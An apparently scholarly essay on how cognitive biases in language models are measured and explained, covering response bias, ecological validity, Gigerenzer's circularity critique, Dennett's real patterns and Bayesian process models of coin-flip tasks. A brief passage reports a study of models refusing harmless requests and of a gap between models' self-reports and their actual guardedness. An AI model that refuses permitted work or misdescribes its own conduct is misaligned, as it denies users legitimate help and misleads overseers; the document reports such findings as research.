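The risk instruments included choices between gambles, which look like the items in a bias test. A model that favours option B appears to seek risk when B is the risky gamble and to avoid it when B is the safe one. Response bias was as serious in these tasks as in the questionnaires. But Meyer and colleagues did not test anchoring, framing or content effects. Tests of these effects use paired versions, which helps protect them against response bias in a way that personality scales are not protected.

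Suppose a model would answer *c* without any response bias, and the anchor shifts its answer by *e*. With response bias *b*, it answers *c* + *b* in the control version and *c* + *b* + *e* in the treatment version. The difference is *e*, so the response bias cancels out. Jhang's anchoring index has a similar safeguard. If a model habitually estimates 20% too high, the gap between the logarithms of its two estimates does not change.

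The protection is incomplete, and the scoring formula can be part of the problem. In the earlier example, the answer moved from 50% to 70% with a reference point of 90%, which scored 0.5 on Malberg and colleagues' formula. If response bias adds ten points to both answers, their distances from the reference point become 30 and 10, and the score rises to 0.67 even though the anchor's effect is the same. Kraishan's simpler score is 0.2 in both cases.

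Neither formula works for a model that always picks the top option. Its answer never changes, so it scores zero and looks unbiased. On a personality questionnaire with balanced items, the same model would score near the middle of the scale. As Sühr and colleagues point out, human averages are also near the middle, so the model would look human.

Framing tests need particular care with the order of the options. In the disease problem, a model that always chooses option A shows no framing effect if the certain programme is A in both versions. If the certain programme is A when the outcomes are lives saved and B when they are deaths, the same habit exactly reproduces the human pattern. To prevent this, a test can keep the order the same in both versions of each item and reverse it in both versions for half the items. Position can also distort results in one of the gambling tasks that Meyer and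 colleagues used, because the position of the risky option depends on whether the gamble involves gains or losses. A preference for one position is therefore confounded with any real difference between gains and losses.

In tests of logical validity, the usual response bias is a preference for "yes" or "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Average accuracy can hide this bias. If 80% of the arguments in a test are valid, a model that calls everything valid scores 80%. The benchmark's baseline therefore uses the lower of the accuracies on valid and invalid arguments, which for this model is zero. A test of content effects needs both believable and unbelievable conclusions among the valid arguments and among the invalid ones. Otherwise, a model that calls everything valid could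 seem to be swayed by plausibility.

Kraishan fixed the set of 30 items before running any model, which rules out choosing the items that give the most striking result. *CogBias* (2026) uses only tasks with a computable correct answer, so a researcher can check whether a model also answers wrongly when the element meant to trigger the bias is removed.

Nobody seems to have done the same decomposition for anchoring or framing, so the share of variation in anchoring scores that comes from response bias is unknown. With these precautions, it would be a mistake to assume that it is also 81–90%.

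### Test scores and behaviour in realistic tasks

Even a test without response bias may fail to predict what a model does elsewhere. Psychologists call the match between test scores and behaviour in realistic settings ecological validity. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined the ecological validity of established tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models.

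The researchers paired each test with a task that people might give a model. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men of matching ages and occupations, and the researchers compared how often stereotyped words appeared. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who described themselves as white or black, and the researchers compared the neighbourhoods on measures such as income and unemployment. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which action the advice supported.

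The tests did reasonably well on some of the usual checks. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the items. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, as theory predicts, and respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection). The second correlation could come partly from response bias, since high ratings raise the authority score on every item and the benevolent-sexism score on most. Answers were less stable when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

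But none of the tests predicted behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations between test score and behaviour were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the tasks. For morality, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. In the housing task, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and to black users grew steadily with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.86 on the study's index for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. Larger models also tended to score better on the racism test.

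Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. This explanation of the gap seems plausible to me, but the realistic tasks have validity problems of their own. The published list of "communal", stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about a woman will score as more communal than an identical letter about a man with the pronouns changed. In the housing task, the smallest Gemma model had a racial gap of only 0.01, but its choice of neighbourhoods may have depended little on the request.

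### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity is used on a particular occasion. A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that something else about the task prevented the model from showing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a model can track someone's mistaken belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format even though it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

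*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judgments of grammar. Models did worse with the more demanding methods, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding test may therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between a small and a large model.

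It is not always obvious which demands are incidental. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a dispute over analogy problems on which models' scores had dropped. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the problems also required counting, which is trivial for people but not for a language model. Comparisons with people can also be uneven because human participants often get instructions and practice trials that the models don't.

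The practical solution for a bias test is to change one demand at a time. Suppose a model wrongly says that the argument about penguins and birds is valid. If it also accepts the same form of argument with made-up words, it may not understand validity, or it may call everything valid. Testing it on both valid and invalid arguments would distinguish the two. If it rejects the version with made-up words, the original argument's plausible conclusion probably misled it. If the error disappears when the model can reply in its own words, the answer format was at least part of the problem.

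Correct answers need the same scrutiny. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that high accuracy does not establish competence if a shallow shortcut could produce the same answers. For example, a model that calls every argument invalid gets the penguin question right.

This distinction can explain away only so much of a bias. A framing effect is a sensitivity to how a question is worded, so a correct answer to another wording is no reason to dismiss it. Similarly, a model that stops making an error when it writes out a chain of thought is able to avoid the error, but it still makes the error when it answers directly, which matters to anyone who uses it that way.

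### The case for human tests

The most modest reply to these criticisms from researchers who give models human questionnaires is that they never meant to attribute human traits to models. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "psychological profile" only as shorthand for patterns of answers under a standard prompt. This avoids the objection that a model has no personality to measure, but the pattern can still change with the choice of questionnaire items.

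A bolder reply is that some tests have passed the proper checks. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) accepts a personality measurement as valid only if it meets a set of criteria for reliability and construct validity. Jung and colleagues report that the test did well for 8 of 18 models. *CAPE* (2025) cites such work as having shown that the questionnaires are valid for language models. But the 2023 study created its sample of respondents by giving the models descriptions of different people to imitate, so its results can show that a questionnaire picks up an assigned character. Meyer and colleagues tested models in their default state, so their findings are compatible with those of the 2023 study.

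Freiesleben defends human theories as a starting point because people will interpret words such as "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. It therefore helps if the tests use that sense too, and researchers can revise the theory where models turn out to differ. Sühr and colleagues first want evidence that a test works the same way for people and models. This condition, called measurement invariance, requires that a person and a model with the same level of a trait have the same probability of giving each answer. Without it, the same score can mean different things for a person and a model, which also matters for claims that a model anchors more or less than people do.

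The questionnaires may be too general. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly. They tested 11 models and found that broad personality scores predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour. They also asked the models about their intentions and attitudes towards particular behaviours, such as taking risks in a card game or giving in to pressure from others. When these questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across three tasks, about as well as in people.

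The result was much weaker when the task came in a separate conversation from the questionnaire. The correlation for giving in to pressure fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it seemed to predict. For honesty, which the researchers measured by how models expressed and revised their confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. When the researchers pooled the results across tasks, only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive correlation.

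Questions written for models may not solve the problem either. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The five resulting scales were very reliable, with alphas of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' actual responses was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports rated it far less guarded than the average model, while human raters judged it slightly more guarded. The wordiness scale had the highest correlation, 0.40, though with 25 models even that figure is uncertain.

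Models may still differ from one another in stable ways. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on properties such as concreteness and morality. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its reactions to individual words. These reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, and a model's reactions on one property helped to predict its reactions on others. It is not yet known whether they also predict what a model does outside the rating task.

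## When naming a bias explains anything

Suppose a model shows anchoring on a test that has a defensible standard and good protection against response bias. Saying that the model gave a high estimate *because of* its anchoring bias may only repeat that observation, even though it sounds like a causal explanation.

### The circularity argument

The argument against such explanations has two premises and a conclusion:

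1. An explanation of a behaviour must say more than that the behaviour occurs.
2. "Anchoring bias" means that someone's estimates move towards irrelevant numbers.
3. So "the estimate moved towards the number because of anchoring bias" means only that it moved because such estimates move, which explains nothing.

Gigerenzer has made versions of this argument to other psychologists since the 1990s. He often compares their explanations to a joke by Molière, in which opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormative properties". In *Surrogates for Theory*, a 2009 essay for the Association for Psychological Science, he calls this kind of explanation a circular restatement. One of his examples is belief bias, where researchers explained the joint influence of logic and prior belief by proposing two reasoning systems, one for each. Another is "availability bias", which some authors use interchangeably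 with "availability heuristic", so one term covers both the error and its supposed cause.

Gigerenzer also objects to what he calls one-word explanations. His 1998 article, *Surrogates for theories*, describes them as broad nouns that relate to the phenomenon but specify no mechanism, according to the extracts in *Theories in Psychology* (2013). Such a word differs from the phenomenon but is loose enough to fit any result. For example, many people expect black after a run of reds at roulette, but expect a basketball player to score again after a run of successful shots. Psychologists attributed both of these opposite expectations to representativeness. Similarly, Gigerenzer noted in 1996 that representativeness was the usual explanation when people ignored how common something was, but when they relied too much on how common it was, one could just as easily say that they had anchored on that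 information.

The circularity argument fails to distinguish explaining one answer from explaining a general tendency. If someone attributes a model's overestimate of a river's length to anchoring, they imply that the estimate would have been lower without the number in the prompt. That could be false, since the model might have the wrong figure for the river, or the software might have picked an unlikely token. Even Molière's doctor implies that the opium caused the sleep, and not the late hour. But the argument is right that "anchoring bias" doesn't explain why the model anchors at all.

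A tendency can explain a single answer from a model even if nobody has yet explained the tendency. *Hanging on to the Edges* points out that scientific explanations nearly always need deeper explanations themselves, so it would be unfair to demand one that leaves nothing further to explain.

### Kahneman and Tversky's defence

Gigerenzer complained that nobody had properly defined representativeness. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that it needed no prior definition because researchers could measure it separately from the judgments it was supposed to explain. They had given people a description of a person and a list of occupations or fields of study. One group ranked the items by how well the person fitted the stereotype of each, and another by how likely the person was to belong to each. The two rankings were nearly identical, even when participants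 knew that such descriptions were poor predictors.

The similarity rankings came from different people answering a different question, so the explanation isn't circular. But the result doesn't show how the participants judged probability. They may have answered a question about similarity instead, or taken "probable" to mean something like "typical", an ambiguity that also came up in the dispute over narrow norms.

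Kahneman and Tversky also predicted when errors would become rarer. Asked about a health survey of 100 men, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men over 55 who had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. Kahneman and Tversky expected that asking for numbers of men instead of percentages would make it easier to see that one group contains the other. The error rate fell to 25% with this change, and to 11% when they also reversed the order of the questions.

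If that was the reason, asking for numbers should help only people who see both questions. To test this, researchers described 1,000 women like Linda and asked participants how many belonged to various groups. Of the participants who estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. When separate groups made the two estimates, the median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. A purely circular explanation could not have predicted this difference.

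Kahneman and Tversky wrote that asking for numbers provides a "salient cue". Gigerenzer objected that nobody could say in advance which cues are salient. That is a fair criticism of the word "salient", but the prediction about Linda needed only the assumption that people can't notice a relation between two groups if they see just one of them.

The two sides also disagreed about whether psychologists need formal models. Kahneman and Tversky compared their heuristics to the rules of Gestalt psychology, such as the rule that people see similar items as a group. These rules don't predict what people will see in every picture, but they outlasted early attempts to model them. Gigerenzer thought an indeterminate theory could be worse than a wrong one, because nobody can disprove or improve it.

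Gigerenzer (2024), in *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?*, gives an example of what he wants instead. According to the recognition heuristic, a person who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. Suppose this guess is right 80% of the time, that the person is right 60% of the time when both names are familiar, and that the person guesses at random when neither is. Someone who recognises half of all cities will recognise exactly one city in about half of the pairs, both in a quarter and neither in a quarter. The expected score is

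0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.675.

Someone who recognises every city can never use the heuristic and scores 0.60. The person who recognises fewer cities should therefore score seven or eight percentage points higher. A researcher can check both the direction and the size of this effect.

Psychologists know roughly what to expect from a "framing effect" because of decades of experiments on people. A researcher who applies the term to a language model assumes the same expectations hold, without having tested them on the model. They can be badly wrong, as they were for Kraishan's models, whose choices mostly shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

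### Four grades of claim about anchoring

Someone who says that a model shows anchoring bias may be labelling its behaviour, describing a regularity with known limits, proposing a process model or identifying a mechanism. Jhang's result for Qwen3-8B can illustrate all four.

As a label, "Qwen3-8B anchors" just restates that result. It needs a sound test with paired prompts as evidence, and it justifies little beyond expecting similar results on similar questions.

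A regularity with known limits also specifies where the effect appears, what strengthens it and what removes it. The claim that several estimates reduce anchoring is at best a regularity about some models, since it held for Qwen3-8B but not for gpt-oss-120b. To establish a regularity with known limits, researchers need to choose new tasks and conditions before they see the results, including some in which the effect should disappear. The tasks should also differ from one another. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that a mental concept is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, which is a useful standard for biases too. If "anchoring" covers only one kind of question, a description of that kind of question would be just as useful.

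A regularity linking input to behaviour can be useful even without an account of how one leads to the other. Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, writes such regularities as *b* = *f*(*s*), where *s* is the input and *b* the behaviour. The laws of conditioning had this form, and they worked well for training animals and predicting their behaviour. But researchers then found that rats learn to avoid a flavour after a single bout of nausea, yet hardly learn to avoid it when it comes with an electric shock. The laws gave no indication that the type of punishment would matter so much.

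A process model specifies the steps from the prompt to the estimate. Suppose a model would answer 100 without any anchor. It may start from the anchor and adjust until it reaches the nearest plausible value, say 125 from above and 80 from below. Or it may average its own guess with the anchor on a logarithmic scale, giving the anchor a weight of 0.55. After anchors of 150 and 67, both processes produce estimates of 125 and 80, so Jhang's index is 0.55 either way. With more extreme anchors they come apart:

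| Process | Estimate after 400 | Estimate after 25 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to the nearest plausible value | 125 | 80 | 0.16 |
| Averaging with a weight of 0.55 | 214 | 47 | 0.55 |

Evidence for a process model has to come from cases like these, where its predictions differ from those of its rivals, because a good fit to the original experiment would support the rivals too.

To identify a mechanism, researchers have to find the parts of the network that carry out the process and show that altering them changes the anchor's effect as expected. This requires access to the model's internals. Researchers can also find the parts without understanding the process, as with the circuits Owusu and colleagues found, so identifying a mechanism doesn't necessarily provide a process model.

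The highest grade isn't always worth the effort. A company deciding whether to keep irrelevant figures out of its prompts needs only the regularity, but it needs more than that to predict whether the problem will survive the next round of training.

### Human biases as a source of hypotheses

In an early project, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) used bias labels without claiming that the labels explained the models' behaviour. They were looking for characteristic errors in OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, two code-writing models that are now long obsolete. They took a human bias, guessed at a similar failure in the models, and altered programming problems in a way that should provoke it. They then checked whether accuracy fell and whether the wrong programs contained traces of the predicted error.

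To test for framing effects, they placed an unrelated, unfinished function before each problem. It ended in a useless line, such as an instruction to do nothing or to print "Hello world!". Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems, but only 2.4% to 10.6% with the extra function, depending on the line. On average, the useless line appeared in 81% of its answers, compared with 4.5% without the extra function.

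In the anchoring experiment, the extra function began like a correct solution and then went wrong. Codex often included the wrong lines in its own program. In one version, it reproduced a telltale wrong line in 26–46% of its solutions but copied the whole function in only 7–12%, so wholesale copying can't account for all of the effect.

The most worrying errors came from attribute substitution, the human tendency to answer an easier question than the one asked. Jones and Steinhardt told Codex to write a program that deletes files containing *all* of several named software packages. With one or two packages, 90% of its programs were correct. With three or more, at least 80% of the prompts produced programs that deleted files they should have kept. Some programs deleted files containing any of the packages. Others checked only for the first package, an error that became more common with longer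 lists, as the researchers had predicted.

A small anchoring experiment on GPT-3 was less convincing. The researchers used 14 factual questions with anchors 50% above or below the true answer. About 43% of the estimates moved towards the anchor and 11% moved away, but 32% of the outputs were gibberish.

None of this requires the biases to be real inside the models. The analogy with people only has to suggest productive tests, and the deletion errors would be just as serious if the idea for the test had come from elsewhere. Jones and Steinhardt call humans a "reference system" and mention evolution and complex systems as alternatives. They did not compare how many failures each source would help find, so their results don't show that human biases are an especially good source of tests. They also acknowledge that models may fail in ways that no known system does.

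The labels are weaker as explanations. The two versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem describe the same options, whereas the framing version in the Codex experiment adds an unrelated piece of code. Jones and Steinhardt themselves suggest that in public code, a function that follows an unfinished one may often be unfinished too. If so, Codex was continuing the file in a likely way, and the term "framing" mainly reflects where the researchers got the idea for their experiment.

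This distinction is easily lost. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says the project showed that biases such as framing can degrade the models' output, which treats the bias that inspired the experiment as the cause of the result.

### Dennett's case for patterns

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) offers a way to take such descriptions seriously without looking for a matching part inside the system. He describes three strategies for predicting what an object will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to the object's material. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer intended, as we do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, having beliefs is just being reliably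 and extensively predictable in this last way.

Daniel Dennett anticipates the objection that his account would give beliefs to everything. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Attributing these states to the lectern adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew it would stay put. Bias labels can also fail to add predictive power when researchers apply them only after seeing the results.

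Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more precise criterion. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, printed as regular stripes with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions may take fewer, and if it does, the pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If a fraction *q* of the dots are exceptions in random places, an efficient list of them takes about

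900 × [−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)] bits.

With 25% exceptions, that is about 730 bits, so the stripes are still worth mentioning. With 50% exceptions, it is 900 bits and there is no longer a pattern.

Anchoring can meet this criterion. Suppose a researcher records for 1,000 questions whether the model's estimate moved towards or away from an irrelevant number. If 90% of the estimates moved towards the number, the researcher can encode the results in about 470 bits instead of 1,000 by stating the rule "towards the number" and listing the exceptions. The rule describes something real about the answers, even if no single component of the network corresponds to it.

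According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour reflects a similar and cleaner pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that a pattern can also result from many small processes, none of which resembles it. In a language model, thousands of small influences on the next token could plausibly add up to anchoring, even if no component is specifically responsible for it.

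The intentional stance fits biases rather badly. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) emphasises that it applies to objects whose behaviour we can predict by assuming they will act rationally, and a bias is a departure from rationality. Dennett accepts that when a person is irrational, the stance may not clearly settle what they believe. The criterion for real patterns avoids this problem because it doesn't assume rationality, and a predictable error shortens the description of behaviour just as well as a predictable success.

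A more serious objection is that a successful prediction doesn't establish the cause. Ptolemy's astronomy, one of Gigerenzer's examples, predicted the positions of the planets using circles around the earth that don't exist. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, reads Dennett's intentional terms as descriptive, unlike those of the ethologist Donald Griffin, who used them to explain what animals do. Dennett himself distinguishes having a strategy that works from knowing why it works. If astrology predicted some people's lives, he writes, we would still want to know why, and astrologers might be no help.

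Data also contain more than one pattern, and the philosopher James McAllister asks how anyone can tell which of them is evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the same data, one using a simple rule with many exceptions and the other a complicated rule with few. If both make money, he sees no need to call either pattern an illusion. That attitude is reasonable for someone who only wants to forecast Qwen3-8B's next estimate.

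Naming the anchoring bias isn't enough for someone who wants to stop it. A warning that the number is random may help if the model uses the number as a hint. But if the number only makes similar numbers more likely to follow, a warning that repeats it could make the anchoring worse.

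## Models of the process, fitted to behaviour

Cognitive scientists choose between rival accounts of how a language model reaches its answers by writing each account as a procedure that assigns a probability to every possible answer. They fit each procedure by finding the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable, then check which procedure predicts best.

Suppose a language model chooses between options A and B 100 times and picks B 85 times. It might pick B with a fixed probability of 0.85, or it might pick whichever option gave the higher reward in the previous round, a rule that matches 91 of the 100 choices. With the best parameter value for each, the first procedure gives the observed choices a geometric mean probability of 0.655, and the second gives them 0.739. The second therefore makes the whole series about 165,000 times as probable as the first does.

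This comparison is fair because each procedure has one parameter. A procedure with twenty parameters might fit the same choices better only because it is more flexible. Researchers therefore usually fit the parameters on one part of the data and score the predictions on the rest.

### Coin flips and the gambler's fallacy

Bigelow and colleagues, who introduced the term cognitive interpretability, used coin flips for their 2023 experiments. Each flip has only two possible values, and psychologists have studied for decades how people think about randomness. Eight flips of a fair coin are as likely to produce TTHTHHTH as HTTTTTTT, with a 1 in 256 chance of each, but most people think the first looks more random. People who try to make up random flips also avoid long runs of heads or tails, a tendency that researchers in this area call the gambler's fallacy.

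In the generation task, the researchers prompted each model for 1,000 flips of a weighted coin and stated the probability of tails. They collected 200 sequences from each model for each of 13 probabilities between 5% and 95%, and kept the first 50 flips of each sequence. They concentrated on text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that is no longer available. Its sequences contained roughly the requested share of tails, but that share varied less between sequences than it would with a real coin. The longest runs of heads or tails were also shorter than a real coin would produce.

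To explain this, Bigelow and colleagues adapted a theory of the human error, which attributes it to limited short-term memory. Their Window Average model looks only at the last *w* flips and tries to balance them:

P(tails) = 2*p* − (share of tails among the last *w* flips), cut off at 0 and 1.

Here *p* is the requested probability of tails, and the researchers set *w* to 5. If *p* is 0.5 and four of the last five flips were tails, the probability of another tails is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. After five tails it is 0, so this procedure never produces six in a row. A fair coin produces a run of six or more in about 54% of 50-flip sequences.

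The Window Average model produced sequences closer to GPT-3.5's than a real coin did, but GPT-3.5 repeated certain long sub-sequences, including some of 20 flips, more often than a five-flip window can explain. GPT-3.5 also mostly wrote "Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails" when the prompt specified exactly 50% tails, but not at 49% or 51%. The Window Average equation does not explain this difference, because changing *p* from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes its result.

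GPT-4 had a weaker version of the bias, and ChatGPT had no clear gambler's fallacy. The equation's justification, that a person may forget what came before the last five flips, does not carry over to a language model, which has the whole sequence in its input. If GPT-3.5 did rely on a short window, it was not because the earlier flips were unavailable.

### When a pattern stops looking random

In the judgment task, Bigelow and colleagues showed a language model a sequence of coin flips and asked whether it came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. Many sequences repeated a short pattern, such as heads-tails-tails. They treated the model's answer as a Bayesian inference between hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before any flips are seen, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed flips if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two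 and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the hypothesis's probability after the flips are seen.

A fair coin gives any particular sequence of *n* flips a likelihood of 1/2ⁿ. A repeating pattern gives its own sequence a likelihood of 1. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,024 against the pattern. Every matching flip doubles the odds in its favour, so after *n* flips they are

2ⁿ / 1,024,

and the two hypotheses are level after ten flips, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The prior isn't arbitrary in the theory that Bigelow and colleagues drew on. It gives a pattern a prior of 1/2ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple patterns should therefore need fewer flips than complicated ones.

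The posterior still has to become a prediction about the next flip. In Bayesian model averaging, every hypothesis contributes in proportion to its posterior:

P(next flip) = Σ P(next flip | *h*) × P(*h* | flips so far).

In Bayesian model selection, only the most probable hypothesis counts:

P(next flip) = P(next flip | *h\**), where *h\** is the hypothesis with the highest posterior.

For the example above, the two rules give these probabilities that the next flip will continue the pattern:

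| Matching flips so far | Posterior of the pattern | Averaging | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | tie |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5 behaved more like the last column. Across nine patterns, it was highly confident that short sequences were random and then, within a few more flips, highly confident that they weren't. The length at which it switched differed between patterns. A later variant, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, made a similar jump when it generated flips. Of the 64 possible six-flip continuations, only three fit a repeating three-flip pattern, one for each starting position. Their total probability rose from a low value to nearly 1 as the prompt included more of the pattern.

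Two controls helped to exclude simpler explanations. With 20 genuinely random sequences, GPT-3.5's average probability for "random" stayed around 0.6 at greater lengths instead of collapsing, so length alone did not cause the switch. The researchers also appended long strings of alternating heads and tails to unanswered exam questions. In most cases GPT-3.5 still gave a high probability to answering the question, even after hundreds of tokens, so a repeating pattern did not usually stop it from doing its task. The smallest model, text-ada-001, would have failed the first control because, although its curves were also S-shaped, it switched at about 50 flips whatever the pattern was.

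Bigelow and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was selecting hypotheses. But its curves were steep, not vertical, so they also described a compromise in which each hypothesis is weighted by its posterior probability raised to a power τ. When τ = 1, this is averaging, and as τ grows, it approaches selection. At τ = 4, the odds in the example are 1:16 after nine flips and 16:1 after eleven.

However, an averaging procedure can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 2⁴⁰ and counts each flip four times, so that a matching flip multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 2. After *n* matching flips its odds are 16ⁿ/2⁴⁰, which equals (2ⁿ/2¹⁰)⁴. The two descriptions agree on every sequence of flips. A sharp transition is therefore good evidence against averaging that weighs the evidence correctly, but not against averaging in general.

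### Learning how biased a coin is

Other researchers have asked whether models can learn a coin's bias from the flips in a prompt. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, modelled this as a running count of heads (*a*) and tails (*b*) in which old flips fade:

*a* ← γ*a* + 1 after heads, *b* ← γ*b* + 1 after tails, with the other count only multiplied by γ.

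The estimated probability of heads is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With γ = 1, nothing fades and the model is standard Bayesian updating. With γ = 0.9, the estimate depends mainly on the last ten flips or so.

If the coin's bias never changes, both versions end up near the right answer, so Gupta and colleagues used a coin that came up heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Twenty flips after the change, standard updating would typically put the probability of heads at about 0.60, and the version with γ = 0.9 would put it at about 0.31. The models' predictions followed the fading version more closely, in some cases almost perfectly. Gupta and colleagues say they are describing the models' predictions and are not claiming that the models are Bayesian internally.

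They attribute most of the remaining errors to poor starting points, since every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found errors in the updating itself. They gave seven open models 100 flips one at a time and read off each model's probability of heads after every flip. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the correct estimate was still moderate. Fading memory alone can't explain this, because it makes estimates jumpier but doesn't, on average, push them past the coin's true bias.

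In these experiments, a run of heads made the models expect more heads, but in the generation task it made GPT-3.5 produce tails. The two results are compatible because the prompt in these experiments leaves the coin's bias to be learned, while the generation prompt states it. A process model fitted to one task can easily predict the wrong direction for the effect of a run in another.

### Adding internal activity to the model

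Bigelow and several of the same co-authors later extended this approach to the inside of the network in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). They used personality questionnaires in which each item asked whether the model would say a given statement. The personas included a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers changed the model's answers by putting up to 128 example answers from the persona into the prompt, and by steering the model, which means adding a vector to its internal activity. They obtained the vector by subtracting the average activity on one set of prompts from that on a contrasting set.

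Their equation for the odds that the model answers as the persona would is

log odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α),

where *N* is the number of examples and *m* the strength of the steering. The constant *b* stands for how plausible the persona is at the start, *a* for how well the vector works, and γ for the evidence in the examples (it is unrelated to Gupta and colleagues' γ). The exponent makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The answers tip towards the persona when the log odds pass 0, which happens at

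*N\** = [−(*am* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, it takes 36 examples without steering, 16 with steering that adds 2 to the log odds, and 4 with steering that adds 4.

The researchers fitted the four parameters to Llama-3.1-8B and predicted its behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted tipping points correlated at 0.97 with the actual ones. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to the effect of the examples alone, because the same four parameters have to account for the effects of the examples, the steering, and the two combined.

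Still, the equation fits averages better than individual responses, covers only two-way distinctions, and fails when the steering is very strong. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Steering could equally be described as adding evidence rather than changing the prior, since the equation only requires it to add a fixed amount to the log odds. The equation also produces an S-shaped curve from ordinary Bayesian updating, a shape that was interpreted as a sign of selection in the 2023 experiments.

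*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work in this series, follows a model as it reads a story. After every sentence, the researchers asked the model how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Simple probes could predict the ratings from the model's internal activity, and steering shifted the ratings in ways the researchers could partly predict. Here they started from the similarities between emotions, because the evidence in a sentence of fiction is much harder to quantify than the evidence in a coin flip.

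### One bias, two processes

Decisions from experience provide the clearest case of a shared bias produced by different processes. In these tasks, people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they can learn only from feedback. They typically behave as if rare events were less likely than they are.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave four such tasks to 110 people and to two small models of the time, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant made 100 choices in one task and, after every choice, saw what both options had paid. The models received their history either as an ordinary chat or as a complete list in every prompt. There were 40 runs for each combination of model, format and task. The table shows the range across the two models and two formats.

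| Option A | Option B | People choosing B | Models choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 74–90% |
| always 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | 28% | 14–49% |
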